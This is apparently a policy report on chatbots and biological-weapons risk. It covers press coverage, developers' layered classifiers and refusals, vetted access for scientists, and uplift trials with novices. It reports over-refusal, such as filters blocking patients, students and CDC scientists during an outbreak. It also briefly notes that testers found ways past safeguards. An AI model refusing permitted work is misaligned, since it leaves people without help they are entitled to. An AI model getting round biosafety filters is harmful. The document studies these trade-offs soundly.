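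In the weeks after the Journal's story, Anthropic's August update made Claude Fable 5 block fewer ordinary biology questions, the opposite of what the story seemed to call for. Anthropic was responding to a different complaint about a different product, so the update does not prove that the Journal had no influence. But it suggests that pressure from frustrated biologists can outweigh a recent scare about weapons, at least at a company whose filters are already very strict.

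The Journal's article also described government pressure that had a much clearer effect than either newspaper story. According to Antena 3, the Commerce Department restricted the use of two Anthropic models abroad, and Anthropic suspended all access to them. The department lifted the restrictions after Anthropic said it had closed off ways around the models' safeguards. It is unclear how much biology had to do with the decision. To show that press coverage led to similar fixes, researchers would need company records or a chatbot's answers to the same test questions before and after publication.

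### What a transcript cannot show

A reporter can show that a chatbot gave an alarming answer but not that the answer helped more than a library book would have. Pearl gives the example of an attack by Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group, whose members had reportedly asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping. Pearl thinks a good book on off-road riding would probably have helped them just as much.

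Readers cannot judge chatbot transcripts about biology themselves, because responsible newspapers leave out the dangerous parts. The Times withheld the name of Relman's pathogen. Readers therefore have to rely on experts, who may have strong opinions about policy. Esvelt has warned about the misuse of biology for years and wants companies to restrict more biological information to approved users. He chose which transcripts to share, though that doesn't make them misleading. The companies also have an obvious interest in calling the transcripts harmless.

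In *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface*, Alexe (2026) ran a small test and compared the chatbot's information with the scientific literature. The information was broadly consistent with public knowledge and did not amount to complete instructions. She still thought it could be useful to a trained person with a laboratory, because the chatbot had gathered and organised it. The companies' reassurances and the experts' alarm can therefore both be partly right. A single transcript is not enough to establish how much time or skill the chatbot saved.

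The number of worrying conversations is also a poor measure of danger. Suppose 400 people asked ChatGPT for dangerous help. Its safeguards would have stopped 95 percent of them if it blocked 380, but only 25 percent if it blocked 100. Both results fit a report that hundreds of people asked and some received guidance. In summaries of the same article, Business Today wrote that OpenAI's systems had blocked most of the requests, while Antena 3 described the models as operating largely without restrictions.

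Yeniçağ made the Journal's story more alarming in its headline, which claimed that ChatGPT had given hundreds of users a recipe for biological weapons. The Journal had reported that hundreds asked but only some received guidance, and it included OpenAI's reply that most of the questions concerned poisons. Realitatea's *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș* places the conversations that the Journal examined in early 2026, while other accounts say they began in the summer of 2025. Failures in 2026 would be harder to dismiss as those of an older, less protected product.

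A similar wave of coverage followed a classroom experiment in 2023. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that chatbots had suggested four possible pandemic pathogens within an hour and given further advice, and that people cited this as an example of how AI could help someone with no scientific training. The exercise had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it could not measure how much more the chatbots helped than a search engine would have.

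An official-looking database may add nothing to the original reporting. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news about harm from AI and uses AI to describe each case. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* classifies the Journal's story as an incident and lists death and injury among the types of harm, although accounts of the story do not describe anyone dying or becoming ill. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) calls the plans in the Times's story "actionable", which the companies disputed. The OECD warns that these entries do not represent its official views, but readers could mistake them for independent confirmation.

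### Bad headlines for refusing and for disclosing

Developers can't escape bad coverage by refusing more questions. The Next Web's article about weak safeguards also reported that Claude had blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak, so a reader could blame AI companies both for answering too much and for answering too little. Criticism from both sides is healthy if it encourages companies to build more accurate classifiers. But a scandal over a weapons answer is likely to spread much further than a complaint from a few frustrated scientists, so a company's managers probably face more pressure to refuse, even if its customers push the other way.

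Press coverage can also harm the reputation of a company that discloses a risk. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 with stronger safeguards as a precaution. NTI's *Risky Business* praised the company's caution and openness as a model for the industry. Fortune (2025) presented ChatGPT Agent as a product that could aid the development of biological weapons, though it also described the safeguards. Both descriptions were defensible, but most customers are more likely to read a business magazine than an assessment by biosecurity specialists.

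Anthropic had a similar experience with its September report on biological misuse. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* had a passage about AI systems "going rogue" and evading human control that mentioned the scientists Anthropic had blocked. In those cases, however, people had misused Claude, and Anthropic had found them and closed their accounts. A company that had not looked for such users would not have appeared in that passage.

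Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company searches its records and finds five serious cases. Publishing them would cost it $10 million in bad press. Keeping quiet would cost nothing unless an employee told a journalist, causing a scandal that cost $150 million. Publishing has the lower expected cost if the chance of a leak is above about 7 percent. But a company that never searched has no findings to publish or leak, so it avoids both costs unless an outsider discovers a problem. The Journal could count hundreds of users largely because OpenAI had identified and banned them.

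### Scrutiny where the law is thin

The best argument for press scrutiny is that it can expose decisions that the law leaves to companies. OpenAI had no federal duty to report the users it banned or to explain a lower rating for GPT-5. Without the Journal's sources, the public might never have learned of the bans or the rating. Some scientists gave the Times their transcripts partly because they hoped public attention would make companies improve their products. Esvelt argued that companies cannot fix problems unless an expert warns them.

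The opposing argument is that companies will fix whatever looks bad. After a damaging story, the easiest response is to block the questions in the published transcripts and leave similar ones alone. The cheap filter in the earlier example was attractive for the same reason. In a related case, the Times found that Anthropic's change to Claude's agricultural filter did not apply to every version of Claude the company still offered. Sanderford said this was intentional, because older models were less likely to provide harmful information. That may be reasonable, but readers who saw only the new model's refusal would have had an incomplete picture of the company's safeguards.

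Reporters are probably better at exposing a company's conduct than at measuring how dangerous its chatbot is. They can use documents and witnesses to establish that managers overruled their staff, but measuring uplift takes a controlled experiment. On this view, the most valuable parts of the Journal's investigation are its accounts of the lowered rating and the decision not to contact the police, even though the chatbot's alarming answers attract more attention.

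Mandatory disclosure makes this kind of reporting easier, because reporters can check what employees say against the documents that California requires developers to publish. It also makes honesty less damaging for a careful company, which is no longer alone in making embarrassing disclosures. However, the law does not clearly require a company to announce that it has lowered a model's rating after release.

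Rules about testers also affect developers' reputations. Because Relman could not name the company, some suspicion fell on every developer that hires biologists, and the responsible company bore only part of the reputational damage. If paid testers had protection like that which the EU's Code gives independent evaluators, it would help journalists direct criticism at the right company, provided that the testers still kept dangerous details secret.

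Confidential reporting can weaken press scrutiny. Under Moran's bill, a company could truthfully tell a journalist that it had reported a failure to the government, and the journalist could not obtain the report. The public would have trouble finding out whether officials had used the report well or ignored it, and a company that had satisfied the government would have less to fear from its critics.

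Governments could keep the conversations secret and still publish yearly counts of the users each developer flagged for biological misuse, the requests it blocked, and the cases it referred to the police. These figures would supply much of what was missing from accounts of the Journal's story. But a low number of flagged users could mean either that few people misused the chatbot or that the developer barely looked, so an independent auditor would also have to check how thoroughly each developer had searched.

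## Refusals, filters and vetted access for biologists

By late 2026 the leading developers had added several layers of protection to keep their chatbots from giving useful answers to dangerous biology questions. They describe these layers in documents published alongside their models, and admit that the protections sometimes fail and often obstruct legitimate scientists. The companies also explain why they added the protections, which helps in judging how much laws, lawsuits and newspapers influenced the decision.

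### From question to answer

A researcher might ask a chatbot why the weakened virus she needs for a live vaccine is growing poorly. The answer might also help someone grow a dangerous virus.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explains how two classifiers would check her question in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks. The first classifier is fast and decides only whether the conversation concerns biology. If it does, a slower model sorts the material into one of three categories:

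- Weaponization is help that has hardly any legitimate use.
- High-risk dual-use material is practical help with designing, altering, growing or spreading an agent that can reproduce.
- Low-risk dual-use material is general explanation of the textbook kind.

The researcher's question probably counts as high-risk, so the system would block a detailed answer however good her reasons were.

The fast classifier keeps costs down because the slow one checks only the conversations that the fast one flags. In OpenAI's tests, the fast classifier recognised 96 percent of biology material, but about a quarter of what it flagged was not about biology. These false alarms waste some computing power but rarely block anyone.

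The chatbot's own training is another safeguard. OpenAI trained the model to refuse all help with weapons and to answer high-risk questions only in general terms, so the researcher might get an explanation of how viruses grow instead of a diagnosis of her problem. Trained refusal adds almost nothing to the cost of an answer, but the developer can change it only by retraining the model. Training alone produced safe responses to about 88 percent of difficult requests written by experienced testers with relevant doctorates. For o4-mini, which OpenAI considered less dangerous, the figure was 78 percent.

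The classifiers also check the answer, because an innocent-looking question can produce a dangerous reply. On examples that OpenAI chose for their difficulty, the slower classifier caught about 84 percent of the dangerous material. If its failures were independent of the failures of training, about 2 percent of dangerous answers would get past both (16 percent of the 12 percent that training missed). The real figure for difficult requests is probably higher, because wording that misleads one model may well mislead another.

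Checking answers while the user waits takes extra computing power, which Anthropic describes as moderate for its own system. According to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company also runs more powerful classifiers on conversations afterwards. These can be more accurate because nobody is waiting for the result.

Account review costs the most per case because it needs people who understand biological threats. At OpenAI, automated systems flag accounts, and reviewers help decide whether to ban them or, in extreme cases, tell the police. OpenAI tested this process on two days of its testers' conversations, and the reviewers banned every active tester. The testers had been trying hard to get dangerous answers, so they were much easier to recognise than a scientist who asks one doubtful question.

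Both companies expect an attacker to need help for weeks or months, which gives reviewers time to notice. Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker if an attacker needs only a little advice. All of these filters can be beaten. British government testers found seven general ways to get past early versions of OpenAI's filters, which the company then repaired.

### What the developers decided

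Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections that it calls AI Safety Level 3. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required these protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy also required them if the company could not yet show that a model was well below that level of capability.

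Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 was that capable. It had considered the same question for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and decided the protections were unnecessary. This time it wanted to practise running them before it needed them, and it said it might relax them if further tests were reassuring. It aimed the new classifiers at long projects that require many connected answers, rather than at single facts that are easy to find elsewhere.

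In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT Agent as "High" capability in biology under its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this level if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could do this, but a staff member quoted by Fortune thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without strong protections. OpenAI gave the same precautionary reason for rating the reasoning version of GPT-5 "High".

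Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the company tested the model for chemical and biological risks in May 2026 under its scaling policy and concluded that it did not go beyond what the company's best model could already do. Anthropic was much more concerned about Claude Fable 5. The company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model could outperform experts on some very complex biological tasks and could significantly help someone developing a weapon.

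Anthropic therefore released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. When the classifier flags a question, a less capable model, Claude Opus 5, answers instead. The August update let Fable 5 handle many more health and classroom questions, but questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still go to Opus 5. IntuitionLabs reports that Anthropic applied Mythos 5's expanded restrictions on dual-use research to a later model, Mythos 5.1.

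These filters cover more than the 2025 ones because Anthropic was worried about more kinds of attackers. In 2025 its main concern was attackers with basic training. By 2026 it also cited American intelligence about states that probably run weapons programmes, and warned that sophisticated users can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. A filter meant to stop expert attackers has to block far more of what legitimate experts ask.

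OpenAI has started to vary how readily its models refuse requests depending on the user. According to the company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra can refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk. OpenAI also reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors, though the comparison covers sensitive subjects in general, not just biology.

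| Date | Model | Main biological safeguard | Reason the developer gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Classifiers on questions and answers, with a narrow target | Responsible Scaling Policy; danger not ruled out |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | Trained refusal, two classifiers and account review | Preparedness Framework; precaution |
| 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Almost all biology questions sent to a weaker model, then fewer from August | The company's own capability tests; threats from states and other skilled attackers |
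| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Stricter refusals for users flagged as high-risk | Preparedness Framework, for the release as a whole |

None of the reasons in the table is a legal requirement. But companies may prefer to present a safeguard as their own choice, so their explanations alone cannot show whether the law influenced them.

### Why most blocks are mistakes

Attackers are so rare that even an accurate filter can block mostly legitimate questions, and reports of suspicious users have the same problem. In an example with invented numbers, a chatbot receives 10 million biology questions a month, of which 100 are malicious. Its filter catches 95 percent of the malicious questions and wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of the legitimate ones. It therefore blocks 95 malicious questions and about 50,000 legitimate ones, so only about one in 500 blocked questions is malicious.

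A stricter version of the filter might catch 99 percent of the malicious questions but wrongly block 1 percent of the legitimate ones. It would stop four more malicious questions and block another 50,000 legitimate ones, or 12,500 for each additional malicious question stopped. That might be worthwhile if one of the four would have led to a pandemic, but it would not be if all four came from people who could never have carried out an attack.

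Having human reviewers correct all these mistakes would be expensive. If each block took ten minutes to check, checking 50,000 a month would take more than 8,300 hours, or the full-time work of about 52 experts. With Fable 5, Anthropic instead makes each mistake less harmful by still giving the user an answer from a weaker model.

A more accurate classifier helps a great deal. If the developer in the example cut its wrongful blocks by 85 percent, about 7,500 would remain, and one block in 80 would be correct. Anthropic reported an 85 percent cut for Fable 5, but its figure counts all biology questions sent to the weaker model, including those the company still thinks should go there.

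OpenAI reported that about 65 percent of the slower classifier's flags were correct on its difficult test examples. That figure can't be compared directly with one in 500, because developers build such tests from borderline and dangerous material, which is rare in ordinary conversations. The test also measures whether the text was dangerous rather than whether the user was, so blocking the vaccine researcher's question would count as a success.

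### How often biologists run into the filters

OpenAI accepted from the start that its safeguards would block some legitimate work, and it set ChatGPT Agent's classifiers to catch as much dangerous material as possible. Where experts disagreed about what to restrict, it thought over-refusal was more likely than a dangerous leak. Its 16 expert testers submitted 179 sets of conversations and complained of needless caution in 25 of them (14 percent). Because the testers chose what to submit, that share is a poor guide to how often an ordinary biologist would have the same trouble. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers.

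Anthropic measured the trade-off more directly in 2025, when it retrained a classifier on new examples of attempts to get around it. The share of later attempts that succeeded fell from 11 percent to about 0.5 percent. But the share of biology questions that the classifier wrongly blocked in GPQA, a collection of graduate-level science questions, rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent.

This was an experiment, and Anthropic thought it could probably undo the increase by adding harmless advanced biology to the training examples. The rate would also be much lower for ordinary users, since few of them ask graduate-level questions. Still, the result suggests that specialists bear much of the burden of the improved security.

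The Fable 5 filter affected far more people. It blocked questions from patients about lab results and symptoms, and from students about basic biology. Anthropic had expected the filter to frustrate legitimate users and released the model anyway. It conceded that even after the August update, Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The government scientists whom Claude blocked during the hantavirus outbreak had a similar complaint.

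No independent group appears to have measured how often chatbots wrongly refuse biologists, or how much research these refusals delay. Without such measurements, a regulator could not tell whether a developer had struck a sensible balance or just blocked whatever was easiest to block.

### Who gets vetted access

Vetted access can reduce over-refusal while keeping the same filter for anonymous users. If 60 percent of the wrongly blocked questions in the example came from people who could pass a check, giving them fuller access would reduce the mistakes from 50,000 a month to 20,000.

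OpenAI offers this access only to organisations. For its ordinary models, OpenAI asks applicants in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* to prove their identity, workplace and authority to apply. The research must fit the institution's mission. The terms also cover protections against misuse by the organisation's own staff, including a named person who oversees access, and require the organisation to report suspected misuse within 24 hours.

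In April 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a separate family of models for biologists, for large American organisations (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). It opened access to eligible organisations worldwide in September. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two levels of access. Discovery is for everyday work, such as analysing data and planning experiments, and comes with closer monitoring. Research is for the most advanced work and requires a further review. OpenAI also sponsors access for trusted developers of biodefence tools.

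In 2025, Anthropic began exempting some customers from its classifiers after checking their legitimacy, compliance with its policies and information security. Its newer Life Sciences Verification Program, which IntuitionLabs describes as invitation-only, gives professionals a more permissive filter on several models. Anthropic is also setting up, with the US government, a programme to give life scientists access to Mythos, its most capable class of models, and had enrolled the first participants by August 2026. Other organisations can register their interest through Anthropic's *Claude Mythos access* and wait to hear whether they may be eligible.

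These programmes suit a drug company much better than a scientist working alone. Independent researchers and community laboratories may have no institution to vouch for them, and a small company may have nobody to run the required controls. University laboratories in the United States can apply for GPT-Rosalind through the head of the laboratory, but those elsewhere need an institution with a business agreement. OpenAI also forbids approved organisations to build GPT-Rosalind into products for their customers, so smaller laboratories cannot get access through a start-up's product. A public health laboratory in a poor country might need help during an outbreak as urgently as Moderna, one of OpenAI's partners, but it would find it harder to meet the conditions.

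Vetting also cannot establish what a person intends. Chan and colleagues warn that insiders can bypass verification and monitoring, which makes safeguards on the model less effective. A state weapons programme that looked like civilian research, as Biopreparat did, might pass many institutional checks. Partly for this reason, OpenAI's plans for vetted access to ChatGPT Agent allowed detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still blocked help with weapons.

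None of the laws on safety plans, testing and audits requires a developer to offer vetted access. The EU's Code comes closest to rewarding it, by listing it among the safeguards developers may use to reduce risk. A company could comply with the American state laws while giving biologists no way to appeal a refusal. The main incentive to offer vetted access is commercial, since drug companies will pay for a model that answers their questions.

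Liability has influenced the contracts more visibly than it has the filters. OpenAI's terms require a vetted organisation to cover third parties' claims if someone uses its access to break the rules, except for government bodies that cannot legally agree to this. If an attacker had used a laboratory's access to poison the shop worker in the earlier example, OpenAI could try to make the laboratory pay her damages. This gives laboratories a reason to watch their staff. But a small laboratory could not pay the damages from a large attack, so the clause would protect OpenAI less against large claims than against small ones.

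### Which pressure best explains the safeguards

The timing of the first strong safeguards rules out several explanations for them. Anthropic introduced its protections in May 2025 and OpenAI followed on 17 July, before the EU's duties took effect in August and California enacted its law in September. Both companies also acted before the newspaper investigations of 2026 and the lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge, so these cannot have prompted the decisions, though they may have affected later ones.

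The timing does not rule out that developers acted because they expected regulation. The EU had adopted the AI Act in 2024, and every large developer knew that duties were coming. OpenAI described its biological safeguards as building on more than a year of work, so that work may have begun at about the time the Act passed. Companies also developed their safety frameworks while governments were pressing them to test for biological risk, as in the 2023 White House commitments. Governments may therefore have influenced decisions that companies attribute to their own policies.

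In August 2026 Anthropic kept virology questions from reaching Fable 5 but let Opus 5 answer many of them. It was selling both models under the same laws, and the difference reflected what the company thought each model could do.

Other developers facing much the same legal pressure did less. Anthropic noted in May 2025 that most language models lacked classifiers like its own. The roughly 30 models in Scale AI's chemistry tests usually answered dual-use questions. The reseller that Anthropic banned in the mosquito-borne virus case soon found more permissive models elsewhere. Some of those models may have been too weak to need strict filters. But if the law had been the main reason for safeguards, companies with similar models should have had more similar safeguards.

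Fear of fines is also a poor explanation for how strict Fable 5's biology filter was at first. Anthropic loosened the filter on 7 August 2026, five days after the European Commission gained the power to fine developers. If Anthropic had been strict mainly to avoid those fines, it would have had little reason to loosen the filter then. The narrower filter may well have satisfied the Code too, so the timing does not prove that Anthropic ignored the Commission.

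The developers' own frameworks and their beliefs about the danger best explain why they added strong safeguards when they did. Commercial pressure explains more about the form those safeguards took. Anthropic said that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed Fable 5's general release by weeks or months. Blocking nearly all biology at first let the company sell the model to everyone else, then win back biologists as the filter improved. The reported warnings to OpenAI staff against refusing too often suggest the same commercial concern.

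A framework is a weaker restraint than a law because the company that wrote it can change it. Anthropic introduced stricter protections in May 2025. On 14 May, it revised its scaling policy so that the security standard accompanying those protections no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. The revision was minor and did not concern answers to biology questions, but no outsider had to approve it.

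The newer laws may therefore do more to preserve safeguards than they did to create them. In 2025 a developer could have removed its biology classifiers without telling anyone. A large developer in California that has included them in its safety framework would now have to announce their removal.

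## How much chatbots help people attempting biological work

Restricting a chatbot's answers can reduce misuse only to the extent that the answers would have helped. Two studies published in February 2026 measured how much models from mid-2025 helped novices. Novices with chatbots did much better on biology problems done at a computer, but were not clearly more likely to finish a long piece of laboratory work.

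### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of chatbot assistance with laboratory work. Most earlier studies had compared written plans, and the few that involved laboratory work had ten participants or fewer, or were very short. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

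For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in the laboratory for four hours a day on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they were trying to make was harmless. They received safety training and a short course on using chatbots, but nobody taught them any biology or told them which materials to use. The staff who assessed their work did not know who had used a chatbot.

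The researchers had decided in advance to judge the chatbots mainly by how many people completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with chatbots did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The chatbot group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance, with 69 percent succeeding with chatbots and 55 percent without. Those with chatbots also succeeded about six days sooner on average.

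Hong and colleagues then divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. The chatbot group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence that chatbots help than the same result on 22 independent tests would be, because somebody who gets stuck early in a task also misses all its later steps. A small early lead can therefore carry through to the end.

The chatbots in the trial ran without safety classifiers, so the results give a rough idea of how much help such classifiers could block.

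### Why the result settles so little

The completion rates alone are consistent with chatbots hindering people, making no difference or helping a lot. People with chatbots were 0.79 times as likely to finish as people without, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6 percent of novices would finish with the internet alone, the rate with chatbots could plausibly be from about 1.6 to 17 percent.

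The interval is so wide because almost nobody finished. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. If two more people with chatbots had finished, their completion rate would have been 7.8 percent and the chatbots would have appeared slightly helpful.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher completion rates. They estimate that if chatbots doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. The table shows roughly how many people a new trial would need for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 percent significance level, assuming 6.6 percent finish without a chatbot.

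| True effect of chatbots | Share who finish with one | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 15 percentage points more | 21.6% | about 80 |
| Twice as many | 13.2% | about 320 |
| 1.42 times as many | 9.4% | about 1,500 |

Another trial of the same size could therefore detect a dramatic improvement in chatbots but would probably miss a modest one.

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that chatbots make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of about 85 percent that the effect is positive. This is the best single estimate available, but the researchers chose the method after seeing how few people finished, and the interval includes no effect. The upper end of the interval makes a very large effect on a single task unlikely, at least for these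 models and users.

On the central estimate, chatbots make success 1.42 times as likely, so 100 of every 142 successful attempts with a chatbot would have succeeded without one. A perfect filter could prevent only the other 42, or about 30 percent. At the upper end of the interval, it could prevent about 62 percent. On the central estimate, the shop worker in the earlier lawsuit would probably fail to prove causation from statistics alone, because the chatbot would not have doubled the attacker's chances.

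Small gains at each stage could multiply over a whole project. If an attacker had to complete three independent stages and a chatbot made each 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the project would be about 2.9 times as likely to succeed. The trial gives little support for this, since the same statistical model's estimate of the gain for the whole core sequence was only 1.32 times, again with a wide interval.

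The conditions of the trial could have made chatbots look either less or more useful than they would be to an attacker. Participants could not study outside the sessions, and 40 percent of those with chatbots never showed the chatbot a picture of their work. A determined attacker might try harder and for longer. But participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy anything, avoid attention or combine the separate tasks into one project.

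### Bad advice from the chatbots

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the chatbots contributed to the low completion rates, which might otherwise be attributed only to novices' clumsiness at the bench. They and their colleagues at RAND and SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risk, read the participants' chatbot conversations and laboratory notebooks.

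They focused on a task in which participants had to assemble pieces of DNA. Participants first had to choose what to combine and how, which they could do entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people with chatbots who ordered materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having ordered the right ones. But many had ordered several possibilities and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a workable plan in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded.

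This changes what the trial suggests about practical skill. The laboratory work looks very hard if 12 people out of 56 succeed, but difficult and still manageable if 12 out of 29 do (41 percent). If better advice had given all 60 people a workable plan, and they had all done as well at the bench as those 29, about 25 would have succeeded. The real number would probably have been lower, because people who worked out a good plan despite bad advice may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

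Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, said the chatbots often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. An expert might have noticed the mistakes. Between the second and eighth weeks, novices with chatbots became less convinced that the chatbots helped, while those without them became more convinced that chatbots would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

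In 2025, chatbots' mistakes gave the public some accidental protection. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make the mistakes the team identified and cope better with badly written questions, so the trial's result may not apply to current chatbots. However, a novice with a correct plan still has to carry it out, and nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

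### Problems on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) got a much clearer result in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study of 57 novices that involved no laboratory work. The participants answered difficult biology questions or wrote programs to solve biological problems, some with chatbots and some with only the internet. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

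The novices' accuracy rose from about 5 percent without chatbots to over 17 percent with them, an increase of about three and a half times. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer rather than the share of right answers. The confidence interval runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance.

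Novices with chatbots did better than experts without them on three of the four tests where the researchers could compare the two groups. In a virology troubleshooting test, for example, the novices scored about 28 percent and the experts 22 percent. However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which is not how a virologist would normally work out why an experiment had failed.

The kind of work explains why this study found so much more help than the laboratory trial better than the age of the models does, because both used models from about the same time. A test question contains the information needed to answer it, and a novice can copy the chatbot's answer without understanding it. Chatbots working alone usually scored higher than novices using them, so many participants would have done better by copying. In a laboratory, a novice has to notice that something is wrong,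 describe it accurately, and then do what the chatbot recommends without killing the cells by mishandling them.

Many people in the laboratory trial went wrong at a stage they could have completed on a computer, so the difference is not only between computer work and hands-on work. In that trial, the novices had to work out for themselves what to ask the chatbot and what information to give it. Novices in Zhang's study also struggled to tell good answers from bad ones. Those with chatbots were right only about 45 percent of the time even when they said they were completely certain.

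Chatbots did not help at all on one of the eight tests, a long virology task for which the researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues think this removed much of the chatbots' advantage, because participants no longer had to find the relevant research. If they are right, some of the benefit on the other tests came from searching the literature, which a patient novice could do without a chatbot. This conclusion is tentative because the virology test had problems, including a missing part of the instructions.

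The study's design was also looser than the laboratory trial's. The written test results depend on only ten people, who alternated between working with and without chatbots. Everyone knew when they were using a chatbot and may have expected to do better with it. These problems could have exaggerated the effect, but they are unlikely to have produced all of it.

### How developers judge their newest models

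Developers have made much stronger claims about their 2026 models than either study supports for 2025 models. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It also concluded that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Both can be true, because a model could save experts a lot of time on known agents without being able to help them invent new ones.

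A company usually reaches such a judgement by combining several kinds of evidence. It compares the model's scores on difficult questions with those of experts, and asks biologists to work with the model and assess how useful it would be to an attacker. It may also run a small trial. In internal trials, Anthropic asked novices with access to Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. It found notable uplift, which contributed to its decision to give Claude Opus 4 stricter protections.

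Written question sets used to be more useful for ruling out danger than for proving it. A model that did much worse than biologists was unlikely to make a novice capable of the work. A high score is harder to interpret, because a model may answer correctly without being able to guide a novice through the work. By May 2026, according to Hindustan Times, the latest models were scoring between 55 and 61 percent on the virology test on which experts averaged 22 percent. An unreleased model that SecureBio tested scored higher than every expert in the comparison. Developers can therefore no longer use these tests to show that their models are safe, and have to decide how much danger a very high score represents.

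In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a statistical method to estimate both the difficulty of each benchmark question and the ability of each model. They found that many questions no longer distinguish between models, but that recent improvements were concentrated in difficult questions thought to be relevant to real risks. This suggests that models have become more capable in ways that matter, although it does not show how much a person would gain from using them.

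Anthropic's warning about well-resourced attackers is especially hard to check. Both February studies tested novices, while a well-resourced group would have trained scientists and its own laboratory. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts may gain more from a chatbot than novices, but nobody has measured in a public randomised trial how much faster or more successful a chatbot would make a team of experts.

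Developers also have financial reasons both to overstate and to understate the risk from their models. Warning that a model outperforms experts advertises its abilities to drug companies, while finding that it is dangerous obliges the developer to pay for safeguards. Anthropic probably believed its own assessment of Fable 5, since it was willing to frustrate legitimate users with a strict filter, but the assessment could still be wrong.

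### Skill or advice

People who think the danger is exaggerated argue that information was never the main obstacle. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, points out that scientists have published instructions for most of the relevant techniques, some decades ago. Biologists learn to carry them out by failing repeatedly beside somebody more experienced. Even moving small amounts of liquid accurately depends on a feel for the material, and students may need more than 50 attempts to get it right. On this view, a chatbot makes information easier to get but does little to help with the harder, hands-on work. In Hindustan Times, Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, similarly says that unleashing a deadly agent takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. The article also describes troubleshooting a delicate experiment as a skill that nobody can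 learn from a textbook alone.

Scientists at SecureBio disagree. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and their colleagues argue that the term covers both basic techniques, which take days to learn with a teacher and weeks without one, and the judgement needed to diagnose a completely new problem, which takes years. They think the simplest routes to a biological weapon require only the basic techniques. They also argue that these techniques are not rare, since American students received about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022 alone.

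The laboratory trial partly supports both sides. Biologists had expected growing cells to be hard to learn without a teacher, yet more than half of the novices managed it within eight weeks. But only about 6 percent completed all three core tasks, even though the novices had a good laboratory and the materials they needed.

The first of these results complicates the case for restricting chatbots, because most of the novices without a chatbot also learned to grow cells. If people can easily learn basic skills from videos and websites, the danger of an attack is greater than the public may suppose, but less of that danger comes from AI. Jia and colleagues make a good case against relying on inexperience for protection. Justifying filters on chatbots would also require showing that chatbots provide something the internet does not.

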